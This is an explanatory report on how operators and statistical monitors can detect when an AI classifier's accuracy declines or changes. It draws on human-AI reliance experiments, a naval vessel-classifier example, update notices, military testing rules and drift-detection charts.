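People may also complain more because they have come to expect more. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Voters can choose the better answer, declare a tie or mark both as bad. The analysis covered only models whose versions stayed fixed between May 2023 and August 2024.

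For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet in 2024, when people cast most of the votes, the stronger model in each pair kept winning about the same share of the votes that named a winner. People seem to have become harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which model was better.

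Part of this rise could have come from new, more demanding voters, but votes from the same network address also became harsher, by 1.9 points a month. Several people can share an address, so this doesn't fully prove that individuals changed their standards. Users might also have begun asking harder questions, though the trend remained after the researchers adjusted for prompt difficulty and subject.

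A slow increase in complaints is hard to interpret because either a gradually worsening model or gradually more demanding users could cause it. Users' rising standards are a poor explanation for a sudden spike like the one on August 29, 2025. A supplier could separate the two slow trends by asking people to judge an unchanged model during the same period. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other fixed models to estimate and correct for how much harsher people had become each month, the average rise for a given model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

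## What can operators notice when they rarely learn whether the system was right?

In most of the experiments so far, people learned the right answer within seconds. The operator of a vessel classifier may see a label, act on it and never find out what the ship was. The operator then has only the image, the label and their own opinion of what the image shows. People in this position tend to trust a system that agrees with them.

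### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked 301 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. For each case, a worker read details about the pair, made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. The workers never learned how any of the dates had turned out.

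The first 20 cases were ones that an earlier group had felt confident about. That group's majority answer was right in 14 of them and wrong in six. Lu and Yin then made up predictions for three models, which agreed with the majority answer in 20, 14 and eight cases. They had each model contradict as many correct majority answers as wrong ones. All three models were therefore right in 14 cases, and a model's agreement with people did not indicate its accuracy.

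The workers then did ten harder cases, for which all three models made identical predictions. Those who had seen the most agreement deferred to the model about half a standard deviation more often than those who had seen the least. They also thought the model was more accurate and competent, and they followed it more often whether it was right or wrong.

In their second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin added one piece of feedback. After the first 20 cases, they told people that the model had been right about either 50% or 80% of them. This figure affected how much people followed the model, and their earlier agreement with the model no longer had a clear effect. An operator who knows that a classifier scored 95% in its acceptance tests might likewise pay little attention to disagreements with it, although these could be the only clue that the figure is out of date. An old test result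 may have less influence, however, because the figure in the experiment was new and described cases people had just seen.

A third experiment, with 402 people, varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. People relied on the model less when it contradicted them on cases they felt sure about, provided they had also felt sure about the cases where it agreed with them. If they had felt unsure about those, the contradictions had no clear effect. An operator who generally feels unsure may therefore not be alarmed by a label that looks plainly wrong. This result is less certain than the others because Lu and Yin excluded the 94 people who had agreed with the model most often, to make the groups comparable.

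Lu and Yin tested how people form an opinion of a model, not whether they notice it getting better or worse. But people who judge a classifier by whether it agrees with them can notice a change only if it affects that agreement.

### How much agreement can reveal

Suppose the classifier has only two labels, "civilian" and "military". The operator and the classifier agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability

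am + (1 − a)(1 − m),

where a is the operator's accuracy and m is the classifier's. The table shows what happens when the classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. The last column gives the number of labels that would provide an ideal observer with as much evidence as 100 checked decisions.

| Operator's accuracy | Agreement before the change | Agreement after it | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
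| 99% | 94% | 89% | about 120 |
| 90% | 86% | 82% | about 330 |
| 70% | 68% | 66% | about 2,300 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

Agreement between the operator and the classifier is weak evidence of the classifier's accuracy for two reasons. When the classifier's accuracy falls by one percentage point, agreement falls by only 2a − 1 points, where a is the operator's accuracy. That is 0.8 points for an operator who is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for one who is right 70% of the time. The operator's mistakes also cause disagreements when the classifier is right. If the classifier goes from five errors in 100 labels to ten, an observer who knows the answers has to notice that errors have doubled, while an operator who is right 70% of the time has to notice that disagreements have risen from 32 to 34.

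It makes sense to rely on confident answers because, as the first row shows, an operator who is right 99% of the time when confident loses little by not knowing the truth. But if the operator is confident about only three images in ten, collecting 120 confident answers takes about 400 labels, and the classifier may have got worse only on the images the operator is unsure about. Having more than two possible labels also helps, since two wrong answers seldom match. If they never matched, the operators in the second and third rows would need about 270 and 760 labels.

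Even a clear fall in agreement is ambiguous, because a decline in either the classifier's or the operator's accuracy can cause the same drop. If the classifier's accuracy stays at 95% while a tired operator's slips from 90% to about 86%, agreement falls from 86% to 82%.

Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, tested how well people can use such evidence. In one of their nine experiments, people judged which of two boxes contained more dots and were right 71% of the time. Two computerised advisers gave them advice. One was right 80% of the time and agreed with them 63% of the time, while the other was right 60% of the time and agreed with them 54% of the time. After 60 trials with each adviser and no feedback, people could choose between the two, and they picked the more accurate one 57% of the time.

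In another experiment, people answered questions about the dates of historical events and were right only 59% of the time. They had 15 trials with each adviser, so the better adviser would agree with them only about 0.5 more times on average. They picked the better adviser 45% of the time, no different from chance. Another group, who learned the right answers, picked the better adviser 67% of the time. In both experiments, the advisers' accuracy differed by about 20 percentage points, four times the size of the changes in the classifier's accuracy.

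People judge advisers by more than agreement. When Jaquiery and Yeung offered a choice between an accurate adviser and one that mostly echoed people's own answers, people without feedback had no overall preference. Some always chose the accurate adviser, and others always chose the one that echoed them. With feedback, people chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss questions about physics, probability and similar subjects with a chatbot. For some students, the chatbot argued for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations, and for others it did so in none. In both groups it agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, so students could not tell from how often it agreed with them whether it was reliable. In the fifth conversation, it argued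 against a correct answer that the student was confident in.

| | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students who learned the answers | 67% gave in | 21% gave in |
| Students who did not | 38% gave in | 48% gave in |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be chance. Without feedback, students acted much the same whether the chatbot's record was perfect or very poor. Yet in an earlier experiment without feedback, students said that the chatbot with the perfect record had been wrong less often (3.0 compared with 4.0 on a seven-point scale), although they gave in to both chatbots about equally often. Some of them seem to have sensed a difference without acting on it.

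People can also notice absurd answers. Jones and colleagues discuss an experiment published in 2000 by Yaniv and Kleinberger, whose participants estimated historical dates and could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. Even someone who doesn't know the exact year of the US Constitution can tell that an adviser who dates it to 1450 lacks knowledge. Similarly, an operator would quickly notice if a classifier started labeling objects in the open sea as tanks, but might never notice if it started mislabeling more trucks as tanks.

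### Mistakes that people and models share

The calculations above assume that the operator and the classifier make their mistakes independently. But haze that causes the classifier to mistake a fishing boat for a patrol boat may cause the operator to make the same mistake. The two then agree, and the operator counts the error as a success.

Suppose again that the operator is right 90% of the time and that the classifier's error rate rises from 5% to 10%. The operator and classifier agree on 86% of images before the rise, and how often they agree afterward depends on which additional images the classifier gets wrong.

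| Share of new errors on images the operator also gets wrong | Agreement after the change |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 82% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 100% | 91% |

In the second row, for each new error that causes a disagreement, another removes one, so agreement stays the same and operators couldn't notice the change however long they watched. In the third row, the classifier appears to have improved.

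The operator and the classifier are likely to make the same errors when they work from the same poor image, or when people who share the operator's misconceptions labelled the classifier's training data. Lu and Yin warn that people who judge a model by whether it agrees with them will rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that could correct them.

Using a model can also make a person's judgement less independent of it. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence that an AI displayed. The effect weakened but persisted when they later decided alone, and it was smaller for people who received immediate feedback. In *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness*, people's average confidence was 70 when their decision matched the advice and 55.6 when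 it didn't. An operator whose confidence comes partly from the classifier can't use that confidence as an independent check on the classifier.

Lu and Yin, like Jaquiery and Yeung, had people answer before they saw any advice. An operator who sees the label together with the image may never form a separate opinion, so a high rate of agreement may mean only that the operator accepts most labels.

### When the inputs change

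A classifier often gets worse because its inputs are unfamiliar, and those inputs may be hard for the operator as well. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied how much people rely on a model when the mix of cases differs from its training data. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), the study found, surprisingly, that people relied on the model more for the unfamiliar cases, although it was less accurate there, apparently because they thought they were doing worse on those cases themselves. This fits the experiments with the vessel aid, in which people tended to accept advice when they thought the aid was more reliable than they were.

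Operators can sensibly rely more on a model that has got worse if their own accuracy has fallen further. Suppose fog lowers the vessel classifier's accuracy from 96% to 86% and the operator's from 90% to 70%. The classifier's lead grows from six points to 16, so the operator has more reason to follow it. But the operator will struggle to judge how much the classifier has deteriorated, because their own errors also make the two disagree more often. Their agreement falls from 87% to 64%, but it would have fallen only to 79% if the classifier alone had got worse.

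Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, also compared familiar with unfamiliar cases, asking participants to predict whether defendants would reoffend or what someone's profession was. Liu and colleagues suggest that a person working with a model is more likely to outperform the model alone on unfamiliar cases, because the model does worse there. If Chiang and Yin's result holds more widely, people rely most heavily on a model in the cases where their own judgement could help most.

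A normal level of agreement in one setting may not be normal in another. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) examined forecasts by people and AI models and found that the relation between the two can vary by topic in ways that are hard to predict. A crew that moves to a new sea would probably have to relearn how often they disagree with the classifier when nothing is wrong.

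Operators could watch for changes in the system's inputs. In *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) gave 60 people a tool for comparing an original set of 5,000 photographs of faces with a newer set of 10,000. The researchers had planted differences, such as hats, smiles or neckties, in 1,000 of the newer photographs. People had 10 to 20 minutes for each of two comparisons and could name up to five differences in each. The hats were found by 58 people, the smiles by 33 and the neckties by nine. On average, each person also named about one difference per comparison that the researchers hadn't planted.

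These people had both sets in front of them and software that pointed out suspicious images, but an operator who wonders whether this month's boats look different from last month's usually has only memory to rely on. A change in the inputs also doesn't show whether the predictions have got worse, as with the web shop that advertised to young people.

### On watch

Armed forces don't appear to publish how many labels an operator sees in a watch, how many of those anyone later confirms, or how long confirmation takes, so any calculation has to start from invented figures.

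Suppose a ship's classifier produces 50 labels a day. The crew learns the truth about one in 50, chosen at random, after a 30-day delay. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 10%, the ideal observer still needs about 100 checked labels to detect the change. Collecting them takes 100 days, and the last result arrives 30 days later. By then the classifier has produced 6,500 labels, with about 325 more errors than at the old rate. An operator who sees only half of the labels, and gets results only for those, would need about 230 days, which is longer than a six-month deployment.

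An operator's agreement with the system is weaker evidence than a confirmed identity, but it is available immediately for every label. At 25 labels a day, an operator who is right 90% of the time could collect 330 comparisons in about two weeks, and one who is right 70% of the time could collect 2,300 in about three months. If the crew learns the true identity for less than about 4% of labels, even the less accurate operator would get more evidence from agreement than from confirmed identities, provided that errors are independent. This requires a written count of every disagreement, because nobody could sense the difference between 16 and 17 disagreements in 50 labels.

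The cases that operators can confirm are also unlikely to be a random sample. Lu and Yin point out that some decisions prevent anyone from learning the outcome. For example, a college that rejects an applicant never sees how that student would have done. Similarly, a crew that stops and searches vessels labelled "armed" learns which of those labels were wrong but nothing about the vessels it lets pass.

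This can hide a serious decline. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 vessels are armed and that the crew inspects every vessel the classifier flags:

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Armed vessels missed | 40 | 95 |
| Civilian vessels flagged | 10 | 5 |
| Total errors | 50 | 100 |
| Vessels inspected | 170 | 110 |
| Inspected vessels that were armed | 94% | 95% |

The classifier's error rate has doubled, yet its record among the vessels that the crew inspects has slightly improved. The only clue is that the classifier flags fewer vessels, which could also mean that there are fewer armed vessels in the area. When the mine-hunting vehicles began to report false mines in a new area, their errors were easier to notice than missed mines would have been, because someone who inspects a false mine finds out that it is harmless, but nobody has a reason to look where a mine was missed.

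Selective checking can also make operators think the system has become less accurate when it hasn't. If a new commander tells the crew to check only doubtful labels instead of a random sample, they will find a higher share of errors even though the classifier is the same.

The easiest identities to confirm may be the least useful. International rules require most large merchant ships to broadcast their identity, so a crew can check many labels for cargo ships and tankers within seconds. Small boats often broadcast nothing, and people who want to hide a vessel's identity can switch off its transmitter or send false information. A classifier could stay highly accurate on merchant ships while getting steadily worse at recognising armed speedboats.

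Even after an attack, operators may not learn quickly what the target was. On August 29, 2021, a US drone in Kabul struck a car the military believed was a threat. After journalists investigated the strike, US Central Command acknowledged on September 17 that it had killed ten civilians. The mistake was human, but an operator who relied on a classifier's label could wait just as long to learn the truth, or longer if no journalists investigated.

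Crews also rotate. Someone who joins the ship after the error rate has reached 10% has never known it to be lower, so that rate will seem normal. If confirmation takes a month, some results will arrive after the operator who saw the images has left. The crew as a whole could still detect the change from a continuous log, but only if successive operators recorded the same things in the same way.

Meanwhile, the ship's surroundings keep changing. A foggy season or the arrival of a fishing fleet can raise the error rate for a few months, and a crew that has just moved to a new theatre will expect things to look different. In each case, the operator can reasonably attribute extra disagreements to the surroundings rather than the software, and will often be right.

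An adversary is harder to allow for because it can choose the inputs. If smugglers find that the classifier regularly mistakes one type of boat for a fishing vessel, they will use that type more often. The classifier's error rate then rises even though nobody has changed the classifier. If the disguise also fools the operator, agreement between operator and classifier stays high. The crew lets these boats pass, so the errors never appear among the checked decisions.

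## How much does telling people about a change help?

A supplier that replaces a model can tell the crew. How much this helps depends on what the operator would otherwise have to work out from checked decisions.

Suppose an operator thinks there is a one in twenty chance that someone replaced the vessel classifier last night with a version that makes twice as many errors. To reach even odds, the operator needs 2.94 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 19). If the errors really have doubled, each checked decision adds 0.021 units on average, so the operator needs to check about 140 decisions. An operator who receives a credible notice knows immediately that the model changed and when, and can count errors from that date instead of considering every possible starting point.

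People can't tell from the notice whether the new model is better or worse, or by how much. Its value as a warning depends on how often a new model is worse than the one it replaces. In this table, the error rate has either doubled or stayed the same.

| What the operator knows | Chance that errors have doubled | Checked decisions needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| No notice, but some reason for suspicion | 1 in 20 | about 140 |
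| A notice, when one update in four doubles the errors | 1 in 4 | about 50 |
| A notice, when one update in 50 does | 1 in 50 | about 190 |
| No notice, from a supplier that announces every update | 1 in 1,000 | about 330 |

The last row shows a drawback of dependable notices. An operator who receives no notice can reasonably conclude that nobody has replaced the model. But fog or a new type of boat can also double the error rate, and an operator who takes the lack of a notice to mean that nothing has changed will need far more evidence to detect the increase.

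After a notice, the operator must also decide how much of the old record still applies. Suppose two of the first ten labels after an update are wrong. An operator who discards the old record would estimate the new error rate at 20%. One who treats the old record as worth 100 labels, five of them wrong, would estimate it at 6.4% (7 of 110). Discarding the record makes sense if the model is completely new, and keeping it makes sense after a minor correction, but a notice that mentions only "an update" could refer to either.

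A notice that a model has changed is much more useful if it includes the new model's measured error rate. If a crew finds that ten of the first 100 labels it checks are wrong, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. A supplier that tests the model on 2,000 labelled images can estimate the rate to within about 1.3 percentage points before the crew sees any of its labels, provided the images resemble those the crew will work with.

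### Telling people how reliable an aid is

The best evidence that such figures help comes from Canadian research on friendly fire, summarised in *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009). The aid in these experiments imitated a rifle-mounted device that sends a laser signal to another soldier. If that soldier's helmet carries a working transponder, it sends back a reply, which identifies the soldier as a friend. No reply could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

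How someone should treat a missing reply depends on how often it means an enemy. Suppose every soldier is either a friend or an enemy, and shooting a friend is as bad as sparing an enemy. If four in five soldiers who don't reply are enemies, a participant should hold fire only when what they see is more than four times as likely for a friend as for an enemy. If two in three are enemies, it only has to be more than twice as likely. The researchers compared how readily people fired with how readily they should have, which showed whether people relied on the aid too much or too little.

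In the first experiment, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 people use aids of different reliability and told half of them how reliable each aid was. People had difficulty estimating the reliability themselves, and those who were told it adjusted their reliance more appropriately. This comes close to comparing an announced change with a silent one, except that the informed participants were told the reliability, which most release notes leave out.

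Bryant reported that people who thought an aid was more reliable trusted it more, and people who trusted it more relied on it more, but their beliefs about its reliability were not closely related to how much they relied on it. The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate relation. In a second experiment, how people activated the aid and the form of its answer affected their trust, but generally not their reliance. An update that only redesigns the screen might therefore change how much operators say they trust a classifier without changing how often they follow it.

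The third experiment, which Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson later published, tested ways to display the aid's reliability. People distinguished enemies from friends better when a graphic dimmed and broke up as reliability fell. They relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined its reliability with its answer instead of showing the two separately. If someone measured a vessel classifier's recent error rate, the classifier could show it beside each label, so the operator wouldn't need to remember a notice from last month.

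### When a notice misleads

There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers changed a classifier's accuracy and told only some users about it. Among researchers who studied updates, Wang and Yin came closest in their experiments with mushrooms and loans, but they told every participant. After 15 cases, participants read that the model was updating, filled in a questionnaire and waited ten seconds for the new version. They never learned whether any of the model's predictions were correct.

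People who had understood the old model were the most likely to see what had changed. In one of the loan experiments, the update replaced odd reasons, such as the month an applicant first opened an account, with sensible ones, such as income. Among participants who could answer three questions about how the old model worked, those whose explanations changed most rated the change almost one standard deviation higher than those whose explanations stayed the same. Wang and Yin found no reliable difference among the other participants. People who never learned how the system used to behave can therefore miss a change even when they are told about it and shown the evidence.

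In all three experiments, participants who thought the explanations had changed more also thought the model had become more accurate, even though the predictions were the same for every group. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect updates to make things better, as advertisements for new products usually promise. But participants answered both questions by rating their agreement with a statement, and some people agree with most statements, which could explain part of this correlation. When the new explanations made less sense to people than the old ones, the direct effect was to lower their opinion of the model's accuracy.

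An operator who also expects improvement may check fewer labels after an update, when the old record is least informative. A warning could have the opposite effect. In another of the Canadian experiments, 28 army reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each soldier they met was hostile. Before each set of 12 encounters, they read a description that either mentioned a general threat or didn't. Bryant reports that the warning made them more likely to report enemies, but not significantly better at identifying real ones. They also mistook friends and civilians for enemies slightly more often, although this effect was marginal.

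Operators who hear that a classifier has changed could similarly find signs of trouble that were always there. Suppose a supplier announces ten harmless updates a year, and the operator looks closely at the first ten checked labels after each. At an error rate of 5%, two or more of those ten will be wrong about 9% of the time. Over the year, the operator has a 59% chance of seeing this at least once, and could then blame an update that did no harm.

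Frequent notices also lose their value, as the third row of the first table shows. Leest and colleagues list "alert fatigue" among the main difficulties that practitioners who monitor models report. It occurs because statistical tests with badly chosen thresholds raise too many alerts. Frequent retraining, a common remedy for slow decay, makes the problem worse for users because it gives suppliers more changes to announce.

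### What guidance and military rules require

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), by Amershi and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, gives designers 18 recommendations. These include telling users when a system adds or updates its capabilities, limiting disruptive changes during updates, and making clear how well the system does what it does. A supplier could tell users about an update by announcing a better vessel classifier, without mentioning that it makes more mistakes in fog. To make clear how well the classifier works, the supplier would need new accuracy figures for each version.

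Military rules concentrate on retesting. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapon systems, including semi-autonomous weapons whose software identifies possible targets for a human operator. The January 2023 version requires further verification and testing when a system changes after its initial operational testing, including regression tests to check that an update has not damaged safety features that worked before. Substantial changes to the algorithms, targets or operating environment of a previously approved autonomous weapon can also require a new review by senior officials.

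The directive's duties towards operators are more general. Operators and commanders must have adequate training and procedures for understanding what the system can and can't do, and the department must review these periodically. The system's interface must give clear feedback on its status. The directive doesn't set a deadline for telling a crew that last night's update changed the error rate. A classifier that only helps a crew choose which boats to inspect may not count as part of a weapon.

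Legal weapons reviews inform the government that is buying or changing a weapon. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. It does not require them to tell operators the result. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. In a 2006 guide, the International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review modified weapons too. But if a ship moves to a foggier sea and its classifier's error rate doubles, there is no modification to review.

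Retesting could nevertheless give operators the error rate they need, but testers would have to measure it in the conditions the crew expects, and someone would have to send it to the ship. A regression test that only reports "pass" isn't enough, because a classifier can keep all its safety features and still make twice as many mistakes.

### Measuring what nobody can announce

Drift doesn't start on a particular date, and often nobody caused it deliberately, so nobody can announce it until someone has measured it. Shewhart's control charts can measure it if each point shows the share of errors in a batch of decisions. The limit is usually three standard deviations above the normal average. For batches of 100 checked decisions and a normal error rate of 5%, the limit is about 11.5%, so at least 12 errors are needed to raise an alarm. Chance alone produces that many or more in about one batch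 in 230.

If the error rate jumps to 10%, about 30% of batches exceed the limit, and the chart takes about 340 decisions to raise an alarm. A CUSUM chart with equally rare false alarms would take about 240. If the error rate instead drifts from 5% to 10% over 1,000 decisions, the chart has about a one-in-three chance of raising no alarm before the drift ends. The chart can fail completely if someone keeps recalculating the normal average from recent batches, because the limit then rises along with the errors.

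A crew that seldom learns the right answers could instead regularly test the classifier on stored images whose answers are known. With 500 images and an alarm at 37 errors, the test would raise a false alarm about 1% of the time and miss a doubling of the error rate about 2% of the time. Reusing the same images makes the test even more sensitive to a silent replacement. Most classifiers always give the same answer to the same image, so even one different answer shows that something in the system has changed.

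The same test can't detect a change in the surroundings. An unchanged classifier will score 95% on last summer's images every week, however badly it does in this winter's fog. To detect this drift, the crew needs new images with known answers, such as images of friendly ships it passes during the deployment. Even a broad set of tests can miss faults, as Anthropic's did in 2025.

Other methods don't require the correct answers. Leest and colleagues distinguish monitoring a model's inputs for shifts from monitoring its predictions. In the earlier example where the crew inspects only vessels the classifier flags as armed, the error rate doubled while the share of flagged vessels fell from 17% to 11%. A CUSUM test on that share, with one false alarm per 1,000 labels, would detect the fall after about 145 labels, or three days at 50 labels a day. But the test can't distinguish a worse classifier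 from a drop in the share of vessels that are armed.

Many classifiers also give each label a certainty score. If labels with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time, the average score estimates the classifier's accuracy. A fall in that average can reveal unfamiliar inputs. The average would probably not fall if a militia started mounting weapons on a familiar fishing boat, because the classifier would still give the boat a high score as a civilian vessel.

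An engineer who receives an alert about inputs or predictions therefore needs to find out what caused it. The web-shop example had two possible causes, harmless advertising and a real change in customers' behaviour. Leest and colleagues add a third, a fault in the software that collects the data. Each needs a different response, so the engineer has to compare the alert with error logs, marketing plans and news about competitors. Engineers often record the reasons for their alert rules only in chat messages or private notes, so the next person on duty may not know what an alert was meant to catch.

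### Classifiers that erase the evidence

Some classifiers keep learning while in use, and this can hide a change from the people who monitor them. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) studied one such classifier, an adaptive random forest, in which ten decision trees vote on each answer. Every tree learns from each new case as soon as the right answer arrives. Each tree also has its own detector, which replaces the tree with a newly trained one when the tree's errors rise.

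The researchers suddenly changed the correct answers in simulated data and ran a CUSUM test on the forest's errors, in which each error adds almost 1 to a total and each correct answer subtracts 0.01. Evidence of the change accumulates only until the forest learns from its mistakes and recovers, so the total depends on both the size of the jump in the error rate and how long it lasts. Larger jumps end sooner. The total peaked at about 33 on average after jumps of 19 to 25 percentage points, but at only 19 after jumps of 50 points.

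As a result, the monitor could miss the largest changes. With an alarm threshold of 25, it missed all jumps below 11 points, 8% of jumps of about 33 points, and 96% of jumps of 50 points. With a threshold of 50, it missed more than 99% of jumps of any size. A threshold of 8 reliably caught jumps above 15 points, but it raised too many false alarms once the data included ordinary errors.

To find out which kind of learning erased the evidence, Minato and colleagues replayed the same data while blocking parts of the forest's response. These are the results for jumps of 33 points and a threshold of 50:

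| What the forest could do after the change | Changes detected out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Adjust its trees but not replace any | 49 |
| Adjust its trees and make one replacement | 18 |
| Adjust and replace trees freely | 0 |

Small adjustments to existing trees prevented 98.6% of the errors that the forest avoided by adapting. The first replacement prevented only 0.7%, but it cut detection by 31 percentage points, probably because, without it, many totals had only just reached the threshold.

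A missed alarm can matter even if the forest recovers and users face extra errors only briefly, because nobody learns that the world has changed. Smugglers may have adopted a new disguise, which a commander would want to know about even if the classifier now recognises it. The recovered classifier may also make mistakes on different cases from before, and Bansal and colleagues found that this harms people who have learned the old pattern.

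The remedies have drawbacks. On simulated financial data, the CUSUM-type monitor detected 913 of 1,080 changes when applied to a forest without built-in detectors, but none when applied to the adaptive forest. However, after the most severe change in another simulation, the simpler forest was right only about 75% of the time, compared with 98% for the adaptive one. A different monitor, which compares recent errors with earlier ones instead of adding them up, detected 1,063 of the 1,080 changes in the adaptive forest. But another test that compares periods raised eight or nine false alarms per 1,000 cases when ordinary errors occurred before the change. On real data about insects, the CUSUM-type monitor raised 86 alarms for a single change in conditions when applied to the adaptive forest, and seven when applied to a single tree. Minato and colleagues attribute much of this to needless replacement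 of trees, since a new tree makes extra mistakes until it has learned enough.

The vessel classifier's change is too small for this kind of monitoring. For jumps below about 12 points, the researchers found no threshold that detected the change and kept false alarms at an acceptable level. But the crew's classifier couldn't adapt as quickly as the forest in the experiments, which learned each right answer before its next prediction. The main experiments focused on sudden changes, so how well an adaptive classifier hides slow drift is still unknown.

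Retraining ashore might have a similar effect. If a supplier retrains the model after every 50 checked decisions, and each retraining brings the error rate back to 5%, the monitor will often raise no alarm, because even the ideal observer needs 100 checked decisions to detect the jump. The supplier's engineers might not realise that anything had happened between versions.

### Reading a chart by eye

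An operator without a statistical test could plot the error rate and look for a change, which at least removes the need to remember the early error rate. In *Can You See The Change?* (Fudolig, Robinson and Vanderplas, 2025), participants looked at groups of scatter plots and chose the one that seemed most different. In the plot that differed, the points shifted up or down partway along. The study had 210 participants, according to an earlier talk about the project (Graphics Working Group, *Can You See The Change?*, 2023).

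People and statistical tests both found large shifts more often than small ones. People did worse when the points were more scattered, and when the shift was small compared with the scatter, its direction and position also affected whether they found it. Fudolig and colleagues found that more confident participants were more often right when the shift was clear, so an operator's confidence about a faint change may be a poor guide to whether the operator is right.

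These participants knew that one plot in each group contained a shift. An operator with a single chart has to decide whether there is any change at all, and older studies found many false alarms in that situation. Speekenbrink and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment by Matyas and Greenwood in which people missed only about 10% of the real changes but typically reported a change in more than 40% of the graphs without one. This contradicted psychologists who studied animal behaviour, who had assumed that judging graphs by eye was cautious because only large effects would stand out.

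Speekenbrink and colleagues' participants did much better with the graphs of water levels, as long as successive fluctuations were independent. But those changes were large, with the water rising on average by about 3.6 times the standard deviation of the random fluctuations. A jump from 5% to 10% would stand out as clearly on an operator's chart only if each point combined about 240 checked decisions. A crew that checked all 50 of its daily labels could add a point every five days, but a crew that found out whether just one label a day was correct would need eight months for each point.
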